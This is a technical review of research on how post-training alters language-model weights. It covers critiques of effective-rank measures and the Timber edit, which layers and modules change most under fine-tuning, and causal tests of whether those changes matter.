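According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence of this in the weights by calculating the entropy effective rank of whole weight matrices W, not of the updates, before and after post-training.

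The effective rank hardly changed. In the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B that Wu and colleagues plotted, the largest change was from 2,725 to 2,732, in one query projection of Qwen3-8B. The effective rank averaged about 85 percent of full rank. They infer that post-training largely preserves the singular subspaces of the weights, and so the knowledge from pretraining.

Effective rank alone doesn't support this inference, because it depends only on the singular values. Randomly rotating all of a matrix's read and write directions would destroy whatever it had learned but leave its effective rank unchanged.

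The measure is also insensitive to small updates of any kind. By Weyl's inequality, adding ΔW to W changes each singular value of W by at most the largest singular value of ΔW. In the seven pairs of base and instruct models that Altaf studied, the update was 1 to 13 percent as large as the weights, so the large singular values of W could change only slightly.

Altaf reproduced the measurement on two of the same pairs and then replaced the real updates with random ones of equal norm. Across all seven pairs, neither kind of update changed the effective rank of W by more than 0.5 percent. The random updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones, so the real updates have some structure, but it is visible only in comparison with random updates.

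He also tested what these random updates did to Qwen3-0.6B on the GSM8K mathematics problems:

| Model | GSM8K, % | Change in effective rank of W, % |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5 | – |
| Base + Gaussian update, two draws | 4.1 and 4.8 | 0.50 (first draw) |
| Base + real singular values in random directions | 5.8 | 0.48 |
| Instruct (base + real update) | 64.5 | 0.13 |
| Instruct + Gaussian update | 11.9 | – |

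Effective rank can thus stay almost unchanged whether an update produces a working assistant or ruins the model. The update with the real singular values but random directions has the same rank as the real update by every measure used here, because these measures depend only on singular values. The real update produced the instruct model, but the one with random directions cut accuracy to 5.8 percent. This strongly supports the view that direction matters more than rank.

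Answer length explains only part of the drop. The randomly changed base models reached the token limit on 29 to 59 percent of the problems, compared with 5 percent for the original. But even when they finished, they were right only 7 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the original. The test covers one model and one task, and it shows only that we can't tell from the effective rank of W whether post-training is deep.

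### Trimming the tail or shrinking the whole update

Wu and colleagues also built a method on effective rank. Instruct models usually do better than base models when they get one attempt at a problem. They often do worse on pass@k for large k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Wu and colleagues wanted to recover some of the base model's variety by undoing a small part of the update. Their edit, Timber, works on each matrix separately:

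1. Decompose ΔW into its singular directions.
2. Calculate its entropy effective rank, round it up to a whole number K, and keep the K strongest directions as they are.
3. Multiply the strengths of all the others by a factor λ below 1. The recommended value is 0.2.

Without any training, this raised the average score on five benchmarks by 0.38 to 1.71 points in all seven models tested. A separate test took several hundred samples per problem from Qwen3-0.6B in thinking mode, where the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Timber raised pass@k on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the advantage grew with k.

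Some of these gains are fragile. In Qwen3-0.6B, 8B and 14B, more than three quarters of the improvement in the average score came from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions and whose scores vary widely after tiny changes. When Wu and colleagues cut off the tail of the Qwen3-8B update, the model scored 47.5 percent on GPQA-Diamond with 99.04 percent of the energy kept, and 44.1 percent with 98.30 percent kept. The unedited model scored 45.6 percent and Timber 48.5 percent.

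The choice of λ may also have inflated the results. Wu and colleagues write that they selected it by performance on AIME'24. But for all seven models, the average they report across the five benchmarks is the highest among the three values of λ. For Qwen3-0.6B, the reported average matches the one for λ = 0.8, although the AIME'24 scores they plot for this model in thinking mode peak at 0.5. With λ fixed at 0.2, the gains range from 0.04 to 1.71 points. Seven positive gains would be unlikely if the edit did nothing and the tests were independent.

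Timber also changes the update very little. In Qwen3-0.6B, it leaves 83 percent of the directions and 98.9 percent of the energy unchanged because the update's effective rank is so high. Based on these figures, λ = 0.2 changes the update by about 8 percent of its norm, and λ = 0.8 changes it by about 2 percent. The model's largest gain, from 23.7 to 28.8 percent on GPQA-Diamond, apparently came from the 2 percent change.

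Altaf tested the edit on Qwen3-0.6B against two alternatives. One shrinks the tail in the same way but uses the stable rank as the cutoff, which affects 53 times as much of the energy. The other has no cutoff and multiplies the whole update by a single factor per matrix, 0.75 on average, so that its norm matches that of the stable-rank edit. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with eight samples each, he found:

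| Edit | Pass@1, % | Pass@8, % | Change in pass@1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 85.1 | – |
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 62.3 | 85.3 | 0.0 (−0.8 to 0.8) |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | 63.1 | 85.9 | +0.7 (0.0 to 1.6) |
| Stable-rank cutoff, λ = 0.5 | 62.9 | 86.9 | +0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 65.8 | 87.8 | +3.4 (2.4 to 4.5) |

Uniform scaling did better than either edit of the tail, so on this benchmark the benefit came from shrinking the update, and choosing directions by their strength added nothing.

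On GPQA-Diamond, Timber changed accuracy by less than one point at each of the three values of λ, with intervals of about three points either way. Uniform scaling, matched this time to a stable-rank edit with λ = 0.2, lowered accuracy from 25.9 to 22.9 percent but raised pass@4 from 46.6 to 54.0 percent. Altaf is cautious about that increase because he made about thirty comparisons and its interval barely excludes zero.

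He did not replicate the GPQA gain, but he used his own prompts and answer extraction, and he allowed 2,048 tokens per answer where Wu and colleagues allowed 8,192. Doubling his limit for λ = 0.2 still produced no gain. He tested only one model and did not test thinking mode, for which Wu and colleagues report their pass@k results. His results make a five-point gain on GPQA-Diamond unlikely in his set-up, but they can't rule out a gain of one to three points. Wu and colleagues found that this model improved by 0.29 points on the five-benchmark average at λ = 0.2, which is far too little for such a test to detect.

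Whether uniform scaling helps also depends on the model and the task. In Llama-3.2-1B, Wu and colleagues found that a factor of 0.95 raised the five-benchmark average from 27.6 to 27.9, while 0.80 lowered it to 26.0. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) weakened the whole update in several model families. The models did better on tasks where the prompt contains a few worked examples, but they followed instructions less well. Wu and colleagues' average includes an instruction-following test, which may be one reason the 0.80 factor lowered it.

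### What to report with a rank

A rank figure needs to be reported with the name of the measure, any cutoff it uses, whether it describes W or ΔW, and the value of the same measure for a random matrix of the same shape. Altaf recommends checking that low precision did not erase the update during training or storage, and that the two checkpoints are related. The share of unchanged weights and the cosine between the checkpoints help check this with little computation. The size of the update relative to the weights also helps, since rounding affects the smallest updates most.

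Claims about alignment also need a comparison with a model trained the same way on data unrelated to alignment. A full report on the instruction update of Qwen2.5-0.5B would give its stable rank as 0.097 of the maximum, compared with 0.436 for noise, 0.178 for the pretrained weights, 0.093 for an update from training on Wikipedia, and 0.094 for one from training on code. It would also include the share of weights that training left unchanged, which was at most about one in 100,000.

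## Which layers and modules change most

The rank of an update does not show how large it is, or which parts of the model it changes most. To find out, researchers compare the sizes of updates across layers and modules. The ranking they get depends on how they measure size, and four measures are in use:

- Absolute norm: ‖ΔW‖, the square root of the update's energy.
- Relative norm: ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, the same norm as a fraction of the pretrained matrix's norm.
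- Mean change per weight: the average absolute change over all weights in the matrix.
- Share of energy: the energy of the update to one part of the model, divided by the energy of the whole update.

An invented example with the shapes of Qwen2.5-0.5B shows how these can disagree. It includes a normalisation layer, which brings each token vector to a standard size and then multiplies every entry by its own trained weight. Such a layer has only 896 weights in this model. Suppose that all of them equal 1, that all weights in the key and gate projections have a size of 0.02, and that fine-tuning changes every weight in a component by the same amount:

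| Component | Number of weights | Change per weight | Absolute norm | Relative norm, % | Share of energy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation layer | 896 | 0.0010 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Key projection | 114,688 | 0.0004 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| Gate projection | 4,358,144 | 0.0002 | 0.42 | 1.0 | 90.1 |

The normalisation layer changes most per weight, and the key projection changes most relative to its pretrained weights. The gate projection's change has the largest norm and accounts for nine tenths of the energy.

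Large matrices tend to score higher on the last two measures because they hold more weights. If fine-tuning moved every weight in a layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B equally far, the three MLP matrices would account for almost 88 percent of the energy, because they hold that share of the weights. Equal movement is a reasonable starting assumption because Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which makes steps similar in length whether the gradients are large or small. A module's share of the energy therefore has to be compared with its share of the weights.

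Comparisons between layers are simpler, because most transformers use the same matrix shapes in every layer. The absolute norm, the mean change and the share of energy then rank the layers in nearly the same order. The relative norm can rank them differently if some layers have larger pretrained weights than others.

### Larger changes in later layers

Several studies find that the changes grow towards the output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights and Mistral-7B. For each layer, the paper reports the square root of the total energy of the updates to the four attention matrices. In OLMo 2 13B, this norm is about 0.05 in the early layers, climbs steadily after the midpoint and exceeds 0.10 in the last layer, a curve the paper calls J-shaped. Since energy is the square of the norm, the last layer's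 update has about four times the energy of an early layer's. The measurement leaves out the MLP, which holds most of the weights in a layer.

Zhao and colleagues tentatively suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it passes back through the layers. Under Adam, a weaker gradient alone would not make the early weights move less, because the optimiser compensates for the gradient's size. They would move less if their gradients also changed sign more often, so that successive steps cancelled out.

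The changes in this experiment were also very small. In a model of this size, the attention matrices of one layer hold roughly 100 million weights, so a norm of 0.1 corresponds to a change of about 0.00001 per weight. The weights of released models can change much more. According to Altaf's measurements, the SFT stage of OLMo 2 1B changed the weights by 9.8 percent of their norm. The J-shaped curve may not hold for such heavy training.

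Zhao and colleagues also compared the token vectors inside the base and tuned models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same geometry. In the 32-billion-weight model, the score stays above 0.98 up to layer 56, then drops to about 0.94 in the last layer. This is weak evidence about the weights, because the residual stream carries every earlier change forward and the vectors would drift apart with depth even if all layers changed equally. They also report a correlation of −0.79 in OLMo 2 13B between a layer's weight change and the similarity of its vectors. This doesn't show that one causes the other, because any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate.

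In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) found that weights also changed more towards the upper layers across a broader set of models. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The base models came from English, Chinese and Japanese projects, and the ten training datasets covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. However, the change in the middle layers correlated best with gains in benchmark scores, and it was also the most similar across base models.

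The pattern also appears in a much larger model of a different design. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, trained LoRA adapters for a model with 120 billion weights and found more than half of the change, by energy, in the last third of the model. If the adapted matrices are evenly distributed over the model's depth, the change in an average layer in the last third had more than twice the energy of the change in an average earlier layer.

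All three studies measure absolute changes. If later layers also have larger pretrained weights, the relative change would rise less steeply across layers, or might not rise at all.

The largest changes are not always in the last layers, either. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, with continued pretraining on Tibetan text and then SFT. Among the MLP matrices, the gate projections in layers 21 to 23 changed most during continued pretraining. During SFT, the largest changes within the layers were in layers 24 to 26. Both groups of layers are about 60 to 75 percent of the way through the model.

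In the updates that Biderman and colleagues measured, the 90% energy rank was lower in the last layers than in the middle ones, so a late layer can have a large update that uses relatively few directions.

The most consistent pattern is that weights change more towards the later layers. It appears in several model families, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. However, nearly all the evidence comes from supervised training, and the layer where the change peaks varies with the model, the data and the modules measured.

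### Tibetan text and the embedding matrix

Studies differ much more in their rankings of modules than in their layer profiles, partly because each study covers a different set of modules. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B first on 200,000 Tibetan texts, then on 50,000 examples for SFT, most of them instructions and translations into Tibetan. After each stage they calculated the absolute norm of the change in all 435 components of the model. Their abstract names Qwen3-4B for this analysis, but the count fits Qwen2.5-3B, which has 12 components in each of 36 layers, plus the embedding matrix, the final normalisation layer and the output head.

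The embedding matrix and the output head changed most in both stages, followed by gate projections in the middle and later layers. Chen and colleagues conclude that training mainly re-anchored the model's tokens and output scores to Tibetan. But the two largest changes are probably one change listed twice, because Qwen2.5-3B uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output head (weight tying).

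The embedding matrix's size also increases the norm of its change. With 151,936 tokens and vectors of 2,048 entries, the matrix has about 311 million weights, compared with 22.5 million in a gate projection. The largest norm after continued pretraining was 28.6, presumably for the embedding matrix. A gate projection with a norm of 7.7 would have changed just as much per weight, so the ranking by absolute norm doesn't show that the embeddings adapted more strongly than the MLP.

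Some independent evidence supports a special role for the output head. He and Cao found that, in released models, post-training disturbed the output head's singular vectors more than those of the other matrices, and the rotations of its read and write directions were less coordinated. They attribute this to the training signal reaching the output head directly rather than through other layers.

Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of about 1.0 between the sizes of the changes in the two stages across the 435 components. They infer that SFT worked largely in the subspace that continued pretraining had established, but this does not follow, because the correlation does not compare the directions of the changes. Changes to large matrices would have large norms in both stages anyway.

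Their average norms suggest that the directions differed:

| Change | Average norm |
|---|---|
| Base model to end of continued pretraining | 2.29 |
| End of continued pretraining to end of SFT | 0.358 |
| Base model to end of SFT | 2.33 |

The measured norm of the total change is 2.33. If the two stages had moved every component in the same direction, it would be 2.65. Movement at right angles would give √(2.29² + 0.358²) = 2.32, treating the averages as the norms of a single matrix. SFT thus seems to have changed the same parts of the model as continued pretraining, but mostly in new directions.

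### A hybrid model before and after rounding

Sandha and colleagues trained a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5. Only eight of its 88 layers use attention. Another 40 are Mamba-2 layers, which carry information forward through the text in a running state of fixed size. The other 40 are mixture-of-experts layers, where each token goes through shared experts, which process every token, and through 22 of 512 small networks called routed experts, which vary by token.

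The researchers put rank-32 adapters on the attention projections, the input projections of the Mamba layers and the shared experts, and trained on records of successful coding sessions. The routed experts had no adapters, so they could not change. Any finding about where the weights changed therefore applies only to the three kinds of module with adapters.

Sandha and colleagues deliberately kept the update very small, and rounding to bf16 removed about two thirds of its norm. They therefore rounded the weights at every training step and calculated the loss on the rounded weights. In the released bf16 model, 52 percent of the change by energy is in the Mamba input projections, 43 percent in the shared experts and 6 percent in attention.

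Their measurements of the same adapter before rounding and in a low-precision format give different splits. The first and third rows below follow from the norms they report:

| Update | Mamba input, % | Shared experts, % | Attention, % | Latent projections, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter before rounding | 58 | 36 | 6 | – |
| Adapter in bf16 | 52 | 43 | 6 | – |
| Same adapter in 8-bit and 4-bit formats | 80 | 0 | 20 | – |
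| Separate run for the 8-bit and 4-bit formats | 78 | – | 12 | 10 |

Rounding to bf16 alone shifts several percentage points of the measured change from the Mamba layers to the shared experts. The shared experts kept 37 percent of their update's norm after rounding, compared with 32 percent for the Mamba projections. Adjacent bf16 values are farther apart for larger weights, so modules with small weights tend to keep more of an update of a given size.

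The effect is much stronger in NVIDIA's low-precision release, which stores the attention and Mamba matrices in an 8-bit format and the experts in a 4-bit format. When Sandha and colleagues merged the same adapter into this version, none of the stored values in the shared experts changed.

For their own low-precision release, they ran the training again. This time they froze the shared experts and adapted the latent projections, another group of matrices in the mixture-of-experts layers, which NVIDIA keeps in bf16. They also quadrupled the learning rate for the 8-bit matrices. The last row of the table reflects these changes as well as the storage format, so the difference between 52 and 78 percent can't be attributed to precision alone.

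Attention received a small share of the energy in the bf16 model mostly because the model has few attention layers. The Mamba input projections received nine times as much energy as attention in total, but they are spread over five times as many layers, so they received only 1.8 times as much per layer.

### Output projections in distilled models

For released pairs of base and post-trained models, the singular value ratios that He and Cao measured allow an estimate of relative size for each module, because the norm of an update is at least as large as the combined change in the singular values:

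‖ΔW‖² ≥ Σ(σᵢ,tuned − σᵢ)²

If training multiplies all singular values by the same factor c, the relative norm is therefore at least |c − 1|. He and Cao give the average factor for the strongest 90 percent of the singular values in each module. For the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the factors imply these approximate minimum changes, as percentages of the pretrained norm:

| Base model | Query | Key | Value | Output | Gate | Up | Down |
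|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 35.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 38.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 41.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 39.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The output projections changed by more than a third of their norm in every model. The other modules may have changed by much more than the minimum, because rotating the singular vectors adds to the update without altering the singular values. So the table shows that the output projections changed a lot, but does not prove that they changed the most.

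Instruction-tuned versions of the same base models have no such outlier. The minimum change is about 9 to 10 percent for all seven modules in the two Qwen2.5-Math models, and below 0.5 percent in the other two. The large change to the output projections therefore seems to come from the recipe DeepSeek used for its distilled models, not from post-training in general. Its size is about the same in both model families and across a ninefold range of model sizes, which also supports this explanation.

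Weight decay could explain the uniform relative norm of 10 percent in the Qwen2.5-Math models. Many training set-ups use weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fixed fraction at every step. Over a long enough run, this would reduce every module by the same factor. The measured change could then be largely shrinkage that has little to do with the training data.

### Normalisation layers in BERT and in current models

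Studies of BERT, a text model from 2018, produced a very different ranking. In *LayerNorm*, ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024) fully fine-tuned BERT-large on the GLUE tasks and calculated the mean absolute change per weight in each component. For most tasks, the normalisation layer at the end of each transformer layer changed most. BERT uses LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation that also adds a trained bias to every entry.

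These layers hold only about 0.015 percent of BERT-large's weights, so their weights would have to move about 80 times as far as the others to have the same total energy. They would probably have ranked near the bottom by absolute norm or share of energy.

ValizadehAslani and Liang also expected larger changes in the upper layers, in line with earlier studies of BERT. They inferred this from Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer. Before fine-tuning, Fisher information was higher for normalisation weights in the final layers than in the first layers.

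He and Cao compared the normalisation weights of base and post-trained versions of current models. Each normalisation layer has a single weight vector, so a cosine is enough to compare directions. Nearly all the cosines were 1, while the vectors' lengths changed by factors that varied somewhat between layers. They conclude that post-training only scales each vector as a whole and does not adjust its entries individually.

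The cosine is too insensitive to support that conclusion. If a vector has 896 weights that all equal 1, and half of them rise by 0.05 while the other half fall by 0.05, the cosine between the old and new vectors is still 0.9988. A change of 0.05 per weight would be much larger than the changes in the large matrices, whose weights are often only a few hundredths in size. Normalisation weights may therefore still change most per weight in current models, even though their direction seems fixed.

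## Whether the layers that change most matter most

Fine-tuning often changes the later layers most, but this doesn't show that a model's new abilities depend on them, because a small change may matter more than a large one. There are three separate questions: where the weights change, where the activations (the vectors that the layers compute) change, and which parts of the model the new behaviour depends on.

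The layers whose weights change, the layers whose activations change and the layers the new behaviour depends on can differ even in a simple case. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the weights of layer 10 in a 32-layer model. The activations then change from layer 10 through layer 32, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and later layers take the result as input. The new behaviour may also depend on layer 20, if that layer turns the new signal into an answer, even though its weights have not changed.

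### How to test what a behaviour depends on

To find out which parts matter, researchers have to intervene in the model. One way is to freeze some layers and train only the others. If the model still learns the task, the trained layers are sufficient, but full fine-tuning may not rely on the same layers, because training can often produce the same behaviour in several places. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) credit an earlier example, surgical fine-tuning (2022), with showing that training only some layers can make a model more robust when its data change.

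Another test is to train every layer and then restore the pretrained weights in some of them. If the new ability disappears, the finished model depends on the updates that were removed. But the score can also fall because the remaining layers were trained together with those updates and no longer work well with the pretrained weights.

Activation patching tests activations instead of weights. Researchers run the model on two inputs, or two models on the same input, and copy some activations from one run into the other. The change in the output shows how much those activations matter. A component can matter a lot in this test even if fine-tuning never changed its weights, because it may already have been necessary before fine-tuning.

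### Weight changes and accuracy gains

Across their large set of fine-tuned models, Harada and colleagues calculated the correlation at each depth between the size of the weight change and the model's overall gain in accuracy. The weight change grew towards the output, but the correlation peaked about 60% of the way through the model. They plot the correlations without giving exact values.

The correlation at 0.6 of the depth held within each base model, so differences between base models can't fully explain it, but differences between datasets still could. Harada and colleagues also found that datasets with lower perplexity under the base model led to larger gains. If such data also changed the middle layers more, that change would correlate with the gains even if it had not caused them.

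A low correlation doesn't show that a layer is unimportant, either. Suppose the last layer changes by about the same amount in every run, and this change makes the model answer in the required format. Restoring that layer's pretrained weights would ruin every model's answers, but the correlation would be close to zero because the size of the change hardly varies between runs.

The activations changed at a similar depth. In the lower half of the models, the vectors for the training text varied along about as many dimensions after fine-tuning as before, but from 0.6 of the depth onwards they varied along more dimensions. The depth where this difference first appears is more informative than its size in later layers, because the residual stream carries earlier changes forward.

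### Training only the middle layers

Harada and colleagues suggest that updating only the middle layers could be more efficient. Zhao and colleagues tested this by dividing each model into five equal groups of layers and placing LoRA adapters in only some of them. They kept the total number of trained weights roughly constant. These are their main results on GSM8K:

| Model | Adapters in all layers, % | Best middle placement, % | Depth of that placement | One end only, % |
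|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 19 | – | – | 13.5 (last fifth) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 | 37.5 | 20–40% | – |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27 | 30 | 20–80% | 22 (first fifth) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 29 | 32 | 20–60% | 25 (first fifth) |

The 7B model's gain of almost ten points is large, but the other two gains are only three points. If each score comes from all 1,319 test problems, chance could easily explain a three-point difference, especially since the table shows the best of several placements. The 32B model did hardly better than the 7B model with adapters in all layers, which suggests that something in the training or scoring limited the larger models' scores.

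The comparison with ordinary LoRA also changes both the number of layers with adapters and the adapters' rank, because adapters in fewer layers need a higher rank to keep the number of trained weights constant. Comparing the middle layers with those at the ends avoids this problem when the two groups are the same size.

The best depth does not match the peak that Harada and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues describe the best placement in the 7B model as upper-middle, but in their notation it is the second fifth from the input. In a finer-grained test on OLMo 2 13B, they trained one tenth of the layers at a time and measured accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech. Accuracy rose from 45.0 percent for the first tenth to 47.7 for the fifth, then fell to 45.0 for the seventh and 38.2 for the last.

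They conclude that the range from 20 to 80 percent of the depth is a broad, stable region. Yet the eighth tenth, which lies inside that range, scored only 42.2 percent, lower than the first tenth, which lies outside it. ToxiGen is usually a choice between toxic and harmless text, so all ten scores may be worse than guessing. The results consistently show that training only the last layers works poorly, but they don't identify one best region.

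Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base and SFT models without further training. In the base version of OLMo 2 13B, inserting the first fifth of the SFT layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points, inserting the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and inserting middle layers raised it by 0.3, or about 42 questions on the full test. The researchers acknowledge that this gain is small and attribute it to the limited difference between the two models. They report the same overall pattern in other models and datasets, but the effects are too small to show on their own that the middle layers hold the new abilities.

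### Finding the important matrices with a mask

Restoring whole blocks of layers can't show which matrices inside them matter. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, therefore tested every weight matrix separately. What they call a layer is a single matrix, such as the query projection in block 5. Their method, ILA, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model, usually with LoRA, until the loss stops changing much.
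2. Freeze the updates and multiply each one by its own factor γᵢ, so that matrix i becomes Wᵢ + γᵢΔWᵢ.
3. Train only these factors to lower the loss on the fine-tuning data, with a limit on how many updates to keep. Ideally, each factor is 0 or 1. In practice, it is a sigmoid function of a trainable score, which can take any value in between.
4. Rank the matrices by score and count the top 75 percent as important.

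They applied it to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after training on three instruction datasets: Alpaca-GPT4, LIMA and No Robots. Within each model, the important matrices overlapped by about 90 percent between datasets. That is about 15 percentage points above chance, because two random selections of 75 percent would share 75 percent of their members on average.

The matrices that ILA leaves out show more clearly how well the rankings from different datasets agree. Llama 2 7B has 224 matrices in its layers, of which 168 count as important and 56 as unimportant. If two datasets share 90 percent of the important ones, or about 151, they also share about 39 of the 56 unimportant ones, compared with 14 expected by chance. The rankings therefore agree well beyond chance, at least on which updates can be left out.

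Shi and colleagues report that freezing the least important quarter of the matrices can improve performance, and that training only the most important 10 to 30 percent gives results comparable to training all of them. The important matrices differed between the two models they tested, so a ranking from one architecture may not apply to another.

It may not apply to every task, either. *LayerIF* estimates each layer's importance from the effect of individual training examples on the validation loss, and finds different layer rankings for different tasks in the same model. The three datasets in the ILA experiments all teach general instruction following, which may be why their rankings were so similar.

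### The attention output projection

Shao and Wu (2025) argue in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* that a model's ability to reason depends mainly on the output projection in attention. They first found that this module changes a lot in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then tested whether those changes matter.

In the first test, they copied one kind of module at a time from the distilled 1.5-billion-weight model into its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The original base model solved two of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, and the distilled model solved seven. The base model solved six with the distilled output projections, but none with either the distilled query, key and value projections or the distilled MLP.

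The gain was only four problems, and it did not carry over to larger models. At 7 billion weights, copying the output projections made the answers longer but not much better. Shao and Wu suspect a mismatch with the normalisation layers, but copying those too did not help.

They then tried selective training. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 worked solutions, with different parts frozen. Training failed to converge unless the embeddings and output head were trainable, so every run included them, along with the normalisation layers:

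| Parts trained | 32B: AIME, % | 32B: MATH-500, % | 32B: GPQA-Diamond, % | 14B: AIME, % | 14B: MATH-500, % | 14B: GPQA-Diamond, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 | 13.3 | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| Embeddings and output head | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 | 13.3 | 72.2 | 41.4 |
| The same and output projections | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 | 26.6 | 84.8 | 48.5 |
| The same and all attention projections | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 85.4 | 49.0 |
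| Everything | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 | 26.6 | 87.2 | 53.0 |

Adding the output projections, which hold about 5 percent of the 32B model's weights, matched full fine-tuning on AIME and came within 2.4 points of it on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, it gave less than half the gain of full fine-tuning. A small part of the model can therefore learn much of the task. It's unclear whether the output projection is special, because no run trained a different module of similar size instead, such as the query projections or a few MLP matrices.

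Results on instruction data, by contrast, give no sign that the output projection matters most. Shi and colleagues trained parts of Llama 2 7B on LIMA and had GPT-4o grade the answers. Training only the MLP gave a score of 3.41 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 3.45 for all modules and 3.31 for the four attention projections. Leaving out the output projection raised the attention score slightly, to 3.35, but all these differences are small.

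Shao and Wu also disabled one kind of module at a time in layers 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B. The model still produced sensible sentences without the output projections but wrote nonsense without the query, key or MLP matrices. They take this as tentative evidence that the output projection handles reasoning while other modules handle conversation.

The calculation inside attention suggests a simpler explanation. Setting either the output projection or the value projection to zero means that attention adds nothing to the residual stream, and in both cases the sentences stayed intact. Setting the query or key projection to zero makes attention average all earlier positions equally, which adds a misleading signal in every affected layer. The test therefore shows that a bad signal from attention does more harm than no signal, but it didn't measure reasoning.

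The diagonal test by Qi and colleagues also suggests that changes to the output projection matter in the distilled 1.5-billion-weight model. But these large changes seem to come from DeepSeek's distillation recipe, so other reasoning models may not share them.

### Where activation changes and causal importance differ

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared activation changes with causal importance layer by layer. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets for each task.

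To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, to the input of a later one. The method compares a normal input with a corrupted one that lacks the decisive words. For the sentence "a sometimes tedious film", the corrupted version hides "tedious". The importance of the edge from component u to component v is

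S(u→v) = | average of ∇L · (a − a′) |

Here a and a′ are the activations on the normal and corrupted inputs. L is the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong answer, and ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v. The product estimates how much L would change if the edge carried the corrupted signal, without a separate run for each edge.

Li and colleagues kept the 400 edges with the highest scores and added up the scores in each layer. Because the scores are approximate, they also patched these edges directly. Performance fell by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent when they patched 400 random edges.

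Attention changed in more layers than were causally important, and the layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the most important. The overall geometry of the activations, measured by CKA, changed most in roughly the last tenth of each model. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly correlated with causal importance, but they give no correlation coefficient.

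The study did not measure weight changes, so it doesn't directly test whether the most heavily updated layers matter most. Its importance scores also cover everything the tuned model needs for the task, including components it needed before fine-tuning. For example, a head that finds the relevant word in a sentence can be essential even if fine-tuning did not change it.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They froze the components that were important for both of two tasks and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one task. In all nine combinations of model and tasks, the model did 2 to 84 percent better on the other task than after ordinary fine-tuning. Changes to the shared components therefore probably caused some of the drop in performance on that task during ordinary fine-tuning. They did not compare this with freezing the same number of random components, which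 could also have protected the other task by limiting the overall change.

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues report that fine-tuning most affects the layers with large shifts in their representations. Because they identify these layers in the model before fine-tuning, their result helps predict where fine-tuning will have an effect. It is still compatible with a weak link between how much a layer changes and how much it matters after fine-tuning.

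Two other causal studies suggest that the middle layers matter most. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied activations from a DPO-trained model into its base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much the base model's preferences shifted. Only a narrow range of middle layers had a strong effect. The result comes from a single pair of models, and it probably depends on which activations are copied. Copying the whole residual stream at the last layer would make the base model's output almost identical to the DPO model's, so the late layers would have the largest effect.

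In *From Behavior to Geometry* (2026), Wang, He and Ling trained LoRA adapters to choose between the meanings of ambiguous words. The adapters created new directions in the middle layers' activations that separated the meanings. Concentrating the adapters in those layers improved results on the training domain and on others. This method also encouraged a variety of ranks and adjusted the answer tokens, so location may explain only part of the gain.

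### The case for the late layers

The strongest evidence that the late layers matter most comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a LoRA adapter on mathematics problems in one layer of Llama 2 7B at a time. Adapters in later layers improved mathematics scores more and harmed general knowledge less than those in earlier layers. Most of these effects were about two percentage points or less.

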